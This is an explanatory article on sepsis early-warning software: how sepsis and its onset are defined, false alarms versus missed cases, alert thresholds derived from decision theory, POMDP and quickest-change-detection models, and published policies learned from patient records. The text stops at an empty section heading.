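# Sepsis early-warning systems: when to alert, false alarms and missed cases

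## What sepsis is and how an alert system works

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and quick breathing, also occur in many other illnesses, so busy staff can overlook it. A sepsis early-warning system is hospital software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes or hours and alerts a nurse or doctor when that risk meets a set rule. Because the software checks every record around the clock, it might catch sepsis sooner, but the overlap with other illnesses causes it to make errors too. A low alert threshold catches nearly every case but produces many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but delays treatment for some septic patients. Most research on these systems relates in some way to the choice of when to alert.

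### The disease and its first treatment

Sepsis usually starts from an ordinary infection. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* (Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues, 2014) found pneumonia or another respiratory infection in 38% of 355 septic patients in an Alabama emergency department, and a urinary tract infection in 33%. Organ dysfunction separates sepsis from a plain infection. The lungs may oxygenate the blood poorly, the kidneys may make less urine, blood pressure may drop, or the patient may become confused. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays so low after intravenous fluids that the patient needs vasopressors (drugs that raise it), and blood lactate, a marker of cells under stress, stays above 2 mmol/L. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and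 colleagues, 2016) put hospital mortality above 10% for sepsis and above 40% for septic shock.

Nobody knows exactly how common sepsis is. WHO's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) gives 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths a year, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. A newer analysis, *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (2025), estimates 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths for 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths. Sepsis deaths surged in 2020 and 2021, which explains part of the gap, but much of the tripling in cases probably comes from how researchers count them. WHO also estimates that 15 of every 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis as a complication of their care, and these patients already have hospital records that software can read.

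Treatment begins with blood cultures (samples in which the laboratory tries to grow the microbe), antibiotics and fluids. Cultures ideally come first because antibiotics make them less likely to detect the microbe. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, cites a study of 325 emergency patients in which 31.4% of cultures were positive before antibiotics and 19.4% about 70 minutes after. How soon antibiotics should follow depends on how likely the clinician thinks sepsis is and whether the patient may be in shock. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) from the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) set a target of one hour when sepsis is probable or shock is possible. When sepsis is possible but there is no shock, they allow up to three hours, with rapid investigation first. When infection is unlikely,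 they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. Observational studies link each hour of delay to higher mortality, but the guideline panel rated the evidence for all of these time limits as very low certainty. For patients whose tissues are short of blood flow, the panel suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult.

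No laboratory test can settle whether a patient has sepsis. Blood cultures are positive in only 10–20% of septic patients, according to Prescott and colleagues, and even with other samples doctors identify a microbe in only 60–70%. Doctors therefore diagnose sepsis by judgement, and anyone building or evaluating an alert system has to replace that judgement with a rule a computer can apply.

### Definitions, and how a rule assigns the onset time

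Three scores recur throughout the literature.

| Score | What it counts | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) | Temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C; heart rate above 90; more than 20 breaths a minute or low blood carbon dioxide; abnormal white cell count | 2 of 4 |
| SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) | 0 to 4 points each for lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys | A rise of 2 points |
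| qSOFA (quick SOFA) | 22 or more breaths a minute; altered mental state; systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less | 2 of 3 |

From 1991 doctors defined sepsis as infection plus two SIRS criteria. Singer and colleagues abandoned that definition because many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection, while one in eight Australian and New Zealand intensive care patients with infection and new organ failure did not meet them. They replaced it with Sepsis-3, which requires suspected infection with life-threatening organ dysfunction, measured in practice as a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. They also offered qSOFA as a quick bedside prompt outside intensive care, but it has performed poorly as a screening tool. In a study of 221,429 ambulance records it identified only 23.1% of sepsis cases, and Prescott and colleagues now recommend SIRS or one of the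 general early-warning scores over qSOFA.

Which patients count as septic depends on the score used. In one hospital cohort, *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* (2026) reports 319 septic patients by SIRS and 269 by SOFA, and 37 of the 269 did not meet the SIRS criteria. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) presents the first update to SOFA in 30 years, with the same six organ systems but new variables and cut-offs. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection. About 10% were septic by only one version, and 39% of those septic by both had a different onset hour.

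The onset hour matters because researchers measure every alert against it, and nobody observes it directly. A program works it out afterwards from the record. It first looks for suspected infection, which under Sepsis-3 usually means a culture followed by antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics followed by a culture within 24. Then it looks for the SOFA rise in a window around that time, often from 48 hours before to 24 hours after. Take an invented patient:

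- **06:00** She arrives in intensive care after a road accident. Her platelets are slightly low, so her SOFA score is 1.
- **13:00** Her mean arterial pressure falls below 70 mm Hg and her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, comes back at 1.5 mg/dL. Each adds a point, and her score is now 3.
- **17:00** A doctor suspects infection and draws blood cultures.
- **18:30** A nurse gives the first of several doses of antibiotics.

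Sepsis-3 does not specify which of these moments is the onset. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found three rules in use: the SOFA rise (13:00 here), the first sign of suspected infection (17:00), or whichever comes first (13:00). An alert at 15:00 would be two hours early under the suspicion rule but two hours late under the other two.

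Other rules set the onset of sepsis at different times. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023) places it 15 minutes before the clinician orders a culture or antibiotics. Under SEP-1, a US federal measure of hospital care, onset is when the patient meets the last of three criteria (documented suspicion of infection, two SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction, all within six hours), as *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* explains. The number of cases also depends on the onset rule. Cohen and colleagues counted between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis in the same US intensive care database. The count varied partly because they excluded anyone whose onset fell within four hours of arrival.

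### From a vital sign to the bedside

The rule-based system that Nguyen and colleagues built in Alabama is a simple example. It alerts on any patient with at least two SIRS criteria plus either a systolic blood pressure of 90 mm Hg or less or a raised lactate. Suppose a nurse measures a temperature of 38.4 °C and a heart rate of 104 at 09:10 and enters them into the record. These readings meet two SIRS criteria, but that alone doesn't trigger an alert. At 10:05 the laboratory's computer adds a lactate result above the cut-off. The software rechecks the rule using this result and the earlier vital signs, and alerts. If the nurse had not entered the vital signs until 11:00, the alert would have been delayed until then. Further abnormal results can trigger more alerts, and one patient in the study generated six.

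After an alert, someone has to notice the message, go to the patient, and decide whether to order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert. Some hospitals use a "code sepsis", in which a team of nurses, doctors and sometimes a pharmacist meets at the bedside after a positive screen. Prescott and colleagues suggest using one, based on low-certainty evidence.

During the Alabama pilot the alerts ran silently, so no clinician acted on them. Over three months they flagged 795 patients, and chart reviewers confirmed sepsis in 355 (44.7%). The false alarms came mainly from non-infectious stomach and bowel disorders, injuries and heart disease, all of which can raise the pulse or lactate. Most of these patients were still ill, and 83% were admitted to hospital. The reviewers also read the charts of 300 patients without an alert and found no sepsis, but this is weak evidence that the system misses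 few cases. Their definition of sepsis used the same SIRS, blood pressure and lactate criteria as the alert, so a patient who didn't trigger the alert was unlikely to count as a missed case.

A machine-learned score replaces the fixed rule with a formula fitted to past patients. Cohen and colleagues trained models on 38 variables from the patient record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and 75 more derived from them. The models estimate each patient's risk of sepsis in the next six hours, every hour, and the system alerts when that risk reaches a threshold. They set the threshold to catch 85% of cases in the training data.

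A nurse can check a rule like Alabama's by hand, but the rule treats heart rates of 91 and 150 alike and cannot trigger an alert until the abnormalities are in the record. A learned score can weigh many small changes together and rise before any single value looks alarming. It also reflects the peculiarities of its training data, including the rule used to define sepsis onset and local testing habits. Some models use whether anyone ordered a given test as an input, which gives information about the doctor's suspicions as well as the patient. The 2026 guideline only notes growing interest in artificial intelligence for sepsis screening and calls for comparative studies.

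### Right and wrong alerts

For each patient, the decision whether to alert has four possible outcomes. In an example with 1,000 hospital stays, 5% involve sepsis, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% (it alerts on 80% of septic patients) and a specificity of 90% (it gives no alert for 90% of the others).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true alarms | 95 false alarms | 135 |
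| No alert | 10 missed cases | 855 correctly left alone | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 40/135, or about 30%. A clinician answering these alerts meets 2.4 false alarms for every true one, from a detector that is right about nine in ten of the patients without sepsis. The healthy majority is so large that a small error rate among them outnumbers the true cases. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who have sepsis,

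PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The same detector's PPV drops to 14% if only 2% of the stays involve sepsis, and rises to 47% if 10% do. PPV can be even lower in ambulances. In the comparison that Prescott and colleagues cite, NEWS2, a point score built from vital signs, had a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 81.6% and a PPV of 6.5% in that setting. That PPV means about 14 false alarms for each true one, and the three figures together imply that under 2% of those patients had sepsis.

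Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the alert threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, a score with a high AUROC can still have a very low PPV when sepsis is rare.

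A model's AUROC depends on how sepsis and its onset are defined, so it is hard to interpret without the definition. The best model that Cohen and colleagues tested scored 0.87 with onset at the time of suspicion and 0.83 with onset at the earlier of the two events, largely because the two rules excluded different patients. The difference can be larger between whole definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) applied one model to 198,494 encounters and obtained 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which classified 2.9% of encounters as septic, and 0.94 under SEP-1, which classified 1.2%.

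### Intensive care, wards and emergency departments

Intensive care produces the most frequent data because monitors record pulse and blood pressure continuously, although several SOFA components still depend on blood tests that staff typically run once a day. On a ward, hours may pass between readings. Nurses measure more often when a patient worries them, so the timing of readings also gives information about the patient's condition. *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes* (2017) notes that SOFA is rarely scored on wards because it needs laboratory results. Studies therefore adapt their sepsis labels to the setting. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (2016) dates onset from the first two-point rise in SOFA, whereas *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses qSOFA outside intensive care and dates onset from the suspicion of infection, so a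 six-hour lead time in one study is not equivalent to six hours in the other.

Intensive care patients are also sicker, and their treatment hides the signs of sepsis. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, sedatives alter mental state, and a ventilator may set the breathing rate. Singer and colleagues found that a version of qSOFA predicted death among patients with suspected infection with an AUROC of 0.81 outside intensive care but only 0.66 inside it. Many intensive care patients are already on antibiotics. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports this for 55% of stays in a Berlin dataset and 69% in a US one. For these patients, an alert may add nothing to the treatment, and a new prescription is a poor sign of new infection. Most patients admitted to intensive care with sepsis had failing organs before they arrived, and studies of sepsis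 that begins during the stay usually exclude them. Any sepsis alert in the unit also competes for staff attention with alarms from monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps.

A result from one setting is weak evidence about another, even when both are intensive care units. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* tested models trained on the US data, unchanged, on 40,132 stays in Berlin. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. At a threshold that kept sensitivity at 80%, alarms on patients without sepsis rose from 0.25 to 0.55 an hour, or from about six to thirteen a day for each patient. Some of that drop in performance may come from the labels, because the Berlin records held no culture results and the researchers had to infer infection from three days of antibiotics. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere is likely to face similar differences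 in patients, clinical habits and records.

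## Alert now or wait: the decision model

Every hour, an early-warning system must either alert a clinician about each patient or wait for more readings. The simplest useful model puts the patient in one of two hidden states, not septic or septic. A patient who is not septic becomes septic with a fixed chance *h* each hour, and then stays septic. Each hour also brings a reading, such as a heart rate or a lactate result, which is abnormal more often in septic patients than in others. The model assigns a penalty C_F to an alert on a patient who is not septic, and a penalty *c* to every hour that a septic patient goes without an alert. Both penalties must use the same unit, which could be minutes of nursing time, money or some measure of harm, because only their ratio affects the decision.

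The standard model for problems of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the resulting rewards or penalties. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The decision-maker in an MDP can see the state. For example, *Going faster to see further* uses MDPs to manage perishable stock, where the manager can count what is on the shelf.

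Nobody can see directly whether a patient is septic, so the alert problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought this tool from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. To choose the best action, it is enough to know the belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* explains this for the choice of therapy when a patient's true condition is hidden. With two states, the belief is just the probability *p* that the patient is septic, and a policy is a rule that turns *p* into an action.

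### Updating the belief

The belief changes in two steps each hour. The patient may have become septic since the last reading, so *p* first rises to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

The software then converts this probability to odds (the probability divided by one minus itself) and multiplies the odds by the new reading's likelihood ratio, *L*. This ratio is how many times as often the reading occurs in septic patients as in others. The software converts the result back to a probability by dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds. This is Bayes' rule, in the form that *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives for detecting any sudden change in a stream of data.

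Suppose a reading is abnormal in 60% of hours with sepsis and 20% of hours without it. An abnormal reading then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a normal one has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5. A patient starts with a belief of 1%, the hourly onset chance is 0.2%, and every reading is abnormal:

| Hour | Belief after the onset step | Odds × 3 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.012 × 3 = 0.036 | 3.5% |
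| 2 | 3.7% | 0.038 × 3 = 0.115 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 0.118 × 3 = 0.353 | 26.1% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 0.355 × 3 = 1.066 | 51.6% |

If the second reading had been normal, the belief would have fallen to 1.9% instead of rising to 10.3%. After a long run of normal readings, it settles at about 0.2% rather than zero, because the patient could have become septic in the past hour.

Classifying each reading only as normal or abnormal discards information. A heart rate of 150 should have a higher likelihood ratio than one of 95, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the reading. Mungan finds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that decision models that ignore this recommend testing too rarely.

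### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose for a moment that the system gets only one chance to alert. Let C_M be the cost of a miss. Alerting costs C_F if the patient is not septic, so its expected cost is C_F × (1 − *p*). Staying silent costs C_M if the patient is septic, so its expected cost is C_M × *p*. Alerting is cheaper when C_M × *p* is larger than C_F × (1 − *p*), and the two are equal at

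threshold = C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the patient in the table triggers an alert at the second abnormal hour. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20% and the alert comes at the third abnormal hour. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the alert comes at the fourth. At a ratio of 29, one abnormal reading is enough, and at 99 the system would alert before any reading.

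A 10% threshold can be reasonable even though an alert at an estimated probability of 10.3% is wrong about nine times in ten. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility when one mistake is much worse than the other, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably honest. The formula can also show how much worse someone considers one mistake than the other, given the threshold they choose. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, regards a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. Similarly, a team that chooses its threshold to reach 85% sensitivity, as Cohen and colleagues did, has implicitly judged how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

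Doctors have used the same reasoning for treatment since the 1970s. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe the classic version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Its threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F gives the formula above.

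This version shows that C_M should include only the difference between a septic patient's outcome with the alert and without it, not the whole harm of sepsis. If the patient is already on the right antibiotics, that difference may be close to zero, and the threshold should then be close to 100%. Counting the whole harm is similar to an accounting error Elkan finds in a widely used set of loan data, whose cost table measures some entries from one baseline and some from another.

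Sepsis is harder to fit into this model because organ dysfunction is both part of the Sepsis-3 definition and the harm that early treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that when a disease is defined partly by its outcome, the classic threshold counts that outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm of not treating it. They suggest taking the underlying condition as given and asking how high the risk of the bad outcome must be before treatment is worthwhile. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. For example, if treatment seriously harmed 1% of patients with a known infection and prevented a fifth of organ failures, doctors should treat when the risk of organ failure exceeds 5%. (These figures are invented, and count both harms as equally bad.) Few sepsis alerts are built this way, though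 it may be closer to the decision doctors face.

The formula also needs an accurate probability of sepsis. A learned score can be used as that probability if about one in ten patients who score 10% are septic. Elkan gives a correction for using a score where the disease is more or less common than in the training data, which works as long as septic and non-septic patients each look the same in both settings. If 10% of patients were septic where the model was trained and 2% are septic where it is used, a score of 30% becomes about 7%, which is below the 10% threshold.

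An alert is usually a request to look at the patient or run a test, and treatment follows only if sepsis still seems likely. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) covers this case with two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests in between, using the result to decide whether to treat. An alert that prompts a lactate test can therefore have a much lower threshold than one that prompts antibiotics, because a false alarm does less harm.

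### What waiting buys

A system that runs every hour can wait for the next reading before deciding whether to alert. That reading may separate the septic patients from the rest, but waiting delays the alert by an hour for those who are already septic.

Among 1,000 patients whose estimated probability of sepsis has just reached 10.3%, about 103 are septic. In this example, a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed case 9, and each hour of delay for a septic patient 1. Alerting on everyone now causes 897 false alarms, for a total penalty of 897. Never alerting would give a total of 931, so the single-decision rule narrowly favours alerting. If the system instead waits an hour and alerts only on patients whose next reading is abnormal, the total falls to about 661. By then about 105 patients are septic, and 63 of them trigger an alert. The 42 missed cases add 379, false alarms among the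 895 patients without sepsis add 179, and the hour of delay for the original 103 septic patients adds 103.

Waiting is clearly better here, even though the estimated probability of sepsis is above the single-decision threshold. It remains better unless an hour's delay does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms. The comparison understates the benefit of waiting, because a system that keeps running could still catch some of the 42 an hour or two later. The gain comes entirely from patients whose next reading changes the decision. If the system would alert whatever the reading, waiting only delays treatment.

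A simpler test ignores the next reading altogether. Compare alerting now with alerting an hour from now, come what may. Alerting now costs C_F × (1 − *p*). Alerting in an hour costs *c* × *p* for the delay, plus C_F × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*), since some patients who are not septic now will have become septic by then. The second figure is smaller, and waiting is right, while

*c* × *p* < C_F × *h* × (1 − *p*).

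With both costs at 1 and an onset chance of 0.2%, this holds up to a belief of about 0.2%. Above that level the test is inconclusive, because waiting for another reading may still be right, as it was at 10.3%. Waiting costs at least *c* × *p*, so once that exceeds C_F × (1 − *p*), no reading can be worth waiting for. With the same costs, this upper bound is 50%. The best threshold lies between the two bounds and depends on how informative the readings are.

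### Shiryaev's quickest-detection problem

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this problem in the early 1960s, in work that grew out of radar. His version assumes that readings follow one known pattern before a change and another known pattern after it, that each reading is independent of the others, and that the change has the same chance of happening at every step. The goal is to minimize the average delay while keeping the chance of raising the alarm too early below a chosen limit. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm the first time the belief that the change has happened reaches a fixed threshold.

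It isn't obvious that one fixed number should be enough. The rule could have become stricter or looser as the hours passed. It doesn't, because the onset chance is constant, so a patient with a belief of 8% on Friday faces the same future as one with a belief of 8% on Monday. Writing J(*p*) for the lowest expected cost from belief *p* onwards, the problem reduces to one equation:

J(*p*) = the smaller of [C_F × (1 − *p*)] and [*c* × *p* + the average of J over the next hour's possible beliefs].

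The first term is the expected loss from alerting now, and the other is the expected loss from waiting. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) treats the problem as a two-state POMDP and shows why the solution has to be a threshold. Suppose alerting is best when the belief that a patient has sepsis is 20%, and also when it is 60%. A patient at 40% can be treated as an even mixture of those two cases. Knowing which case applied could only help, so the lowest expected loss at 40% is at least the average of the losses at 20% and 60%. The expected loss from alerting falls linearly as the belief rises, so at 40% it equals that average, and alerting must be best there too. The beliefs at which alerting is best therefore form one unbroken range. That range includes 100%, where an alert cannot be false, so it runs from some threshold upwards.

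Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule on readings whose average rises by one standard deviation at the change, with a 1% chance of change at each step:

| Belief needed for an alarm | Alarms raised before the change | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays the alert by about five more readings. If the average reading carries half as much evidence, that added delay roughly doubles.

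These error rates are far below anything in sepsis alerting. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is false is one minus the belief, so a threshold of 90% guarantees at most 10% false alarms, while a threshold of 10% guarantees only at most 90%. Much of the theory describes what happens as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, and Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that its simplest formulas for the delay can be inaccurate when that rate is not very small. The threshold rule itself still holds at a threshold of 10%, given Shiryaev's assumptions.

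### Setting a limit or a price

Shiryaev fixed a limit on false alarms and minimised the delay. The model above instead adds a penalty for each false alarm and minimises the total. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, because for any limit that a threshold meets exactly, some penalty gives the same threshold.

If a hospital sets fixed penalties for false alarms and delayed treatment, a patient with a given estimated probability of sepsis gets the same decision on a quiet day and a busy one, and the number of alerts rises and falls with the number of sick patients. A cap on false alarms per shift keeps the workload steady but moves the threshold, so a patient who would have triggered an alert on Monday may not on Friday. That can be reasonable when nurses are short of time, because a false alarm does more harm on a busy shift. A cap is also easier to agree on because nobody has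 to say how many false alarms are as bad as an hour of delayed treatment, although any cap implies a number.

The limit on false alarms can also be defined in different ways. Shiryaev limits the chance that an alarm comes before the change. Another common choice is to set a minimum average time to a false alarm when no change happens. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) limits the chance of any false alarm over a period in which there may be no change, and also requires that very few real changes go undetected for longer than a set delay. The detector has to meet both conditions without knowing how long the period will last. This seems the closest of the three to a hospital stay, since most patients never develop sepsis and nobody knows on admission when they will leave.

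### Where the bedside departs from the model

Sepsis rarely begins in a single hour. In the critically ill trauma patients of *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), average temperature and heart rate were already changing about a day before the labelled onset. An alert during that day is a false alarm by Shiryaev's definition, because it comes before the change, but it is what a hospital wants from an early warning. The model can allow for this with more hidden states, such as well, deteriorating and septic, and a delay penalty on the middle state as well. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) treats a change that arrives through several stages this way. The belief then consists of several probabilities, so the threshold can no longer be a single number. Shatskikh and Ludkovski (2015), in *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations*, had the same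 difficulty in deciding when to announce that an epidemic had reached a second region. They penalized false announcements and weeks of delay much as above, but their best policy was a map of conditions under which to announce. The penalty for each hour of delay may also vary. An hour lost in septic shock probably matters more than an hour lost in a mild case, and the utility score of the 2019 PhysioNet sepsis challenge varies its penalties with the time from onset.

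A constant hourly onset chance also implies that everyone eventually becomes septic. At the worked example's 0.2% an hour, 21% of patients would become septic within five days, which is realistic only for a high-risk group. For 5% to become septic in that time, the hourly chance would have to be about 0.04%. The constant chance also raises the belief when there is no evidence. If the patient in the example had no readings at all, the belief would pass 10% after 48 hours and the system would alert simply because time had passed. Ford, James and Molloy (2019), in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, found that weak readings can have the same effect. In their simulations, with an onset chance of 5% per step, the belief rose to near certainty when no change had happened, if the change would have shifted the readings by less than about 0.32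 standard deviations. At 0.2%, the same formula gives a threshold of only 0.06 standard deviations, so ordinary vital signs should be informative enough. Long gaps between readings on a general ward are more likely to cause the problem.

Successive readings from one patient are also far from independent. Someone with a fever at ten o'clock will probably have one at eleven, whatever the cause. If the second abnormal reading in the example merely repeated the first, its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the belief would be 3.7% instead of 10.3%. Multiplying the ratios as if the readings were independent makes the belief too extreme. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayes classifiers. These classifiers still tend to rank cases correctly, so Elkan recommends keeping the score and finding the threshold by trial on real data. That is probably sound advice for sepsis, but the score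 can then no longer be read as the probability that the cost formula requires.

The timing of tests is also informative. Suppose doctors order a lactate in 30% of hours for septic patients and 5% of hours for others. The order alone then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and would raise the estimated probability of sepsis from 1.2% to 6.8% before the result is available. Using the order to predict sepsis is legitimate, but it is a weak reason to alert, because the doctor who ordered the test already suspects something and an alert to that doctor averts little harm. A model can therefore predict sepsis better by using such orders while its alerts become less useful.

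Shiryaev's problem ends at the first alarm, but hospital software must still decide whether to alert again after a false one. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) describes the simplest answer, which is to start from scratch after each alarm. *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) is closer to hospital practice. Its observer watches a signal without penalty but incurs one for each inspection, including those that detect the change. This fits a ward better than Shiryaev's problem, in which a correct alarm carries no penalty. An inspection can also miss a change that has happened, so a negative result lowers the estimated probability of a change, but not to zero. If a nurse's check misses one septic patient in five, a negative check would lower the probability of sepsis in the example from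 10.3% to 2.3%, and two more abnormal hours would bring it back above 10%. This gives a reason to mute alerts after a check and some idea of how long to mute them.

A patient who receives antibiotics and fluids before any alert may look better within hours, and the signs of sepsis may fade from the record while the infection remains. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) considers signals that drift back to normal after a change, and finds that detection works well only if the total evidence keeps growing fast enough. A fuller POMDP would make treatment an action with its own effect on the patient's state. That requires estimating how each patient would have fared under a different treatment, which is the hard part of the published policies computed from hospital records.

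Finally, an alert helps only if someone acts on it. If clinicians respond to a true alert with probability *r*, the alert averts only *r* × C_M on average, and the single-decision threshold becomes C_F / (C_F + *r* × C_M). With C_F = 1, C_M = 9 and a response to half of true alerts, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. A system that clinicians often ignore should therefore alert less often, if each false alarm still takes as much of their time. If *r* falls as false alarms accumulate, each false alarm also reduces the value of later alerts, so the state must include the clinicians' recent experience.

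## Alert policies computed or learned from patient records

To run a decision model on real patients, researchers use hospital records to estimate how often sepsis begins and how readings differ between septic patients and others. They usually choose for themselves how much each mistake matters. Some then solve for the best action in each state. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions on recorded cases, gets a score for each action, and adjusts its choices to raise the total.

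Tsoukalas, Albertson and Tagkopoulos (2015), in *From Data to Optimal Decision Making*, built an early partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for sepsis, but it selects antibiotics, not when to alert. Two later models are closer to alerting. Liu, Khojandi and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning–Enabled Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework*, put a machine-learned classifier inside a small POMDP. Rosenstrom, Meshkinfam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing the First Response to Sepsis*, computed when to give a patient a first treatment and which treatment to give. Hong, Shang and colleagues, in *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the 2019 PhysioNet challenge.

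| Policy | What it tracks | Choices | Data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Hidden state, from no SIRS to septic shock, inferred from temperature, breathing rate, white cells, blood pressure and blood cultures | 32 antibiotic combinations | 1,492 intensive care patients in California, 2010 | Favourable outcome in 49% of cases that matched the policy and 37% of the others |
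| Liu and colleagues | Hidden stage of sepsis, inferred from a classifier's output | Real-time predictions of sepsis | High-frequency signals from bedside monitors | Up to 28% fewer false alarms and up to 8% better precision than machine-learning benchmarks |
| Rosenstrom and colleagues | Visible signs of inflammation, organ dysfunction and shock, plus hospital location | Wait, give fluid, or give an anti-infective drug | 58,382 hospital visits in the north-eastern US, 2013–2016 | First treatment 106 minutes earlier and predicted risk of death 2.2% lower than under actual care |
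| Hong and colleagues | All measurements so far | Predict sepsis or not | About 40,000 patients from the challenge | Average score of −0.15 per patient |

### A classifier inside a POMDP

In Liu and colleagues' system, a random forest or neural network reads the monitor signals, and the POMDP treats its output as an observation. A hidden Markov model of how patients move between stages of sepsis determines how far each output should shift the belief. Liu and colleagues proved that the best policy has the same threshold form as Shiryaev's rule, so the computer only has to search for the best threshold.

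Suppose the classifier flags 80% of septic hours and 10% of other hours (these figures are invented). A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and an hour without one has a ratio of 20/90, or 0.22. If a patient's estimated probability of sepsis starts at 1% and the chance of onset is 0.2% per hour, the first flag raises the estimate to 8.8%. A second flag in the next hour raises it to 44%, while an hour without one lowers it to 2.2%. With an alert threshold of 10%, the system doesn't alert after the first flag but does after two in a row. The classifier alone would have alerted an hour earlier, for both septic and non-septic patients.

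An alert rule that waits for two consecutive flags could produce the same behaviour, so a POMDP should have to beat that rule. It should also have to beat the same classifier with a higher threshold, which cuts false alarms too. Both comparisons need equal sensitivity and lead time. The detector that produces 40 true alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 stays has a PPV of 30%. Cutting its false alarms by 28% leaves 68, which raises the PPV to 37% if all 40 true alarms remain. If ten true alarms are lost as well, the PPV rises only to 31% and missed cases double from 10 to 20.

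Precision is another name for PPV, so the reported gain of up to 8% suggests that Liu and colleagues did not simply trade true alarms for false ones. But "up to" refers to the best of several comparisons, and the two best figures may come from different comparisons.

### When a tuned threshold is enough

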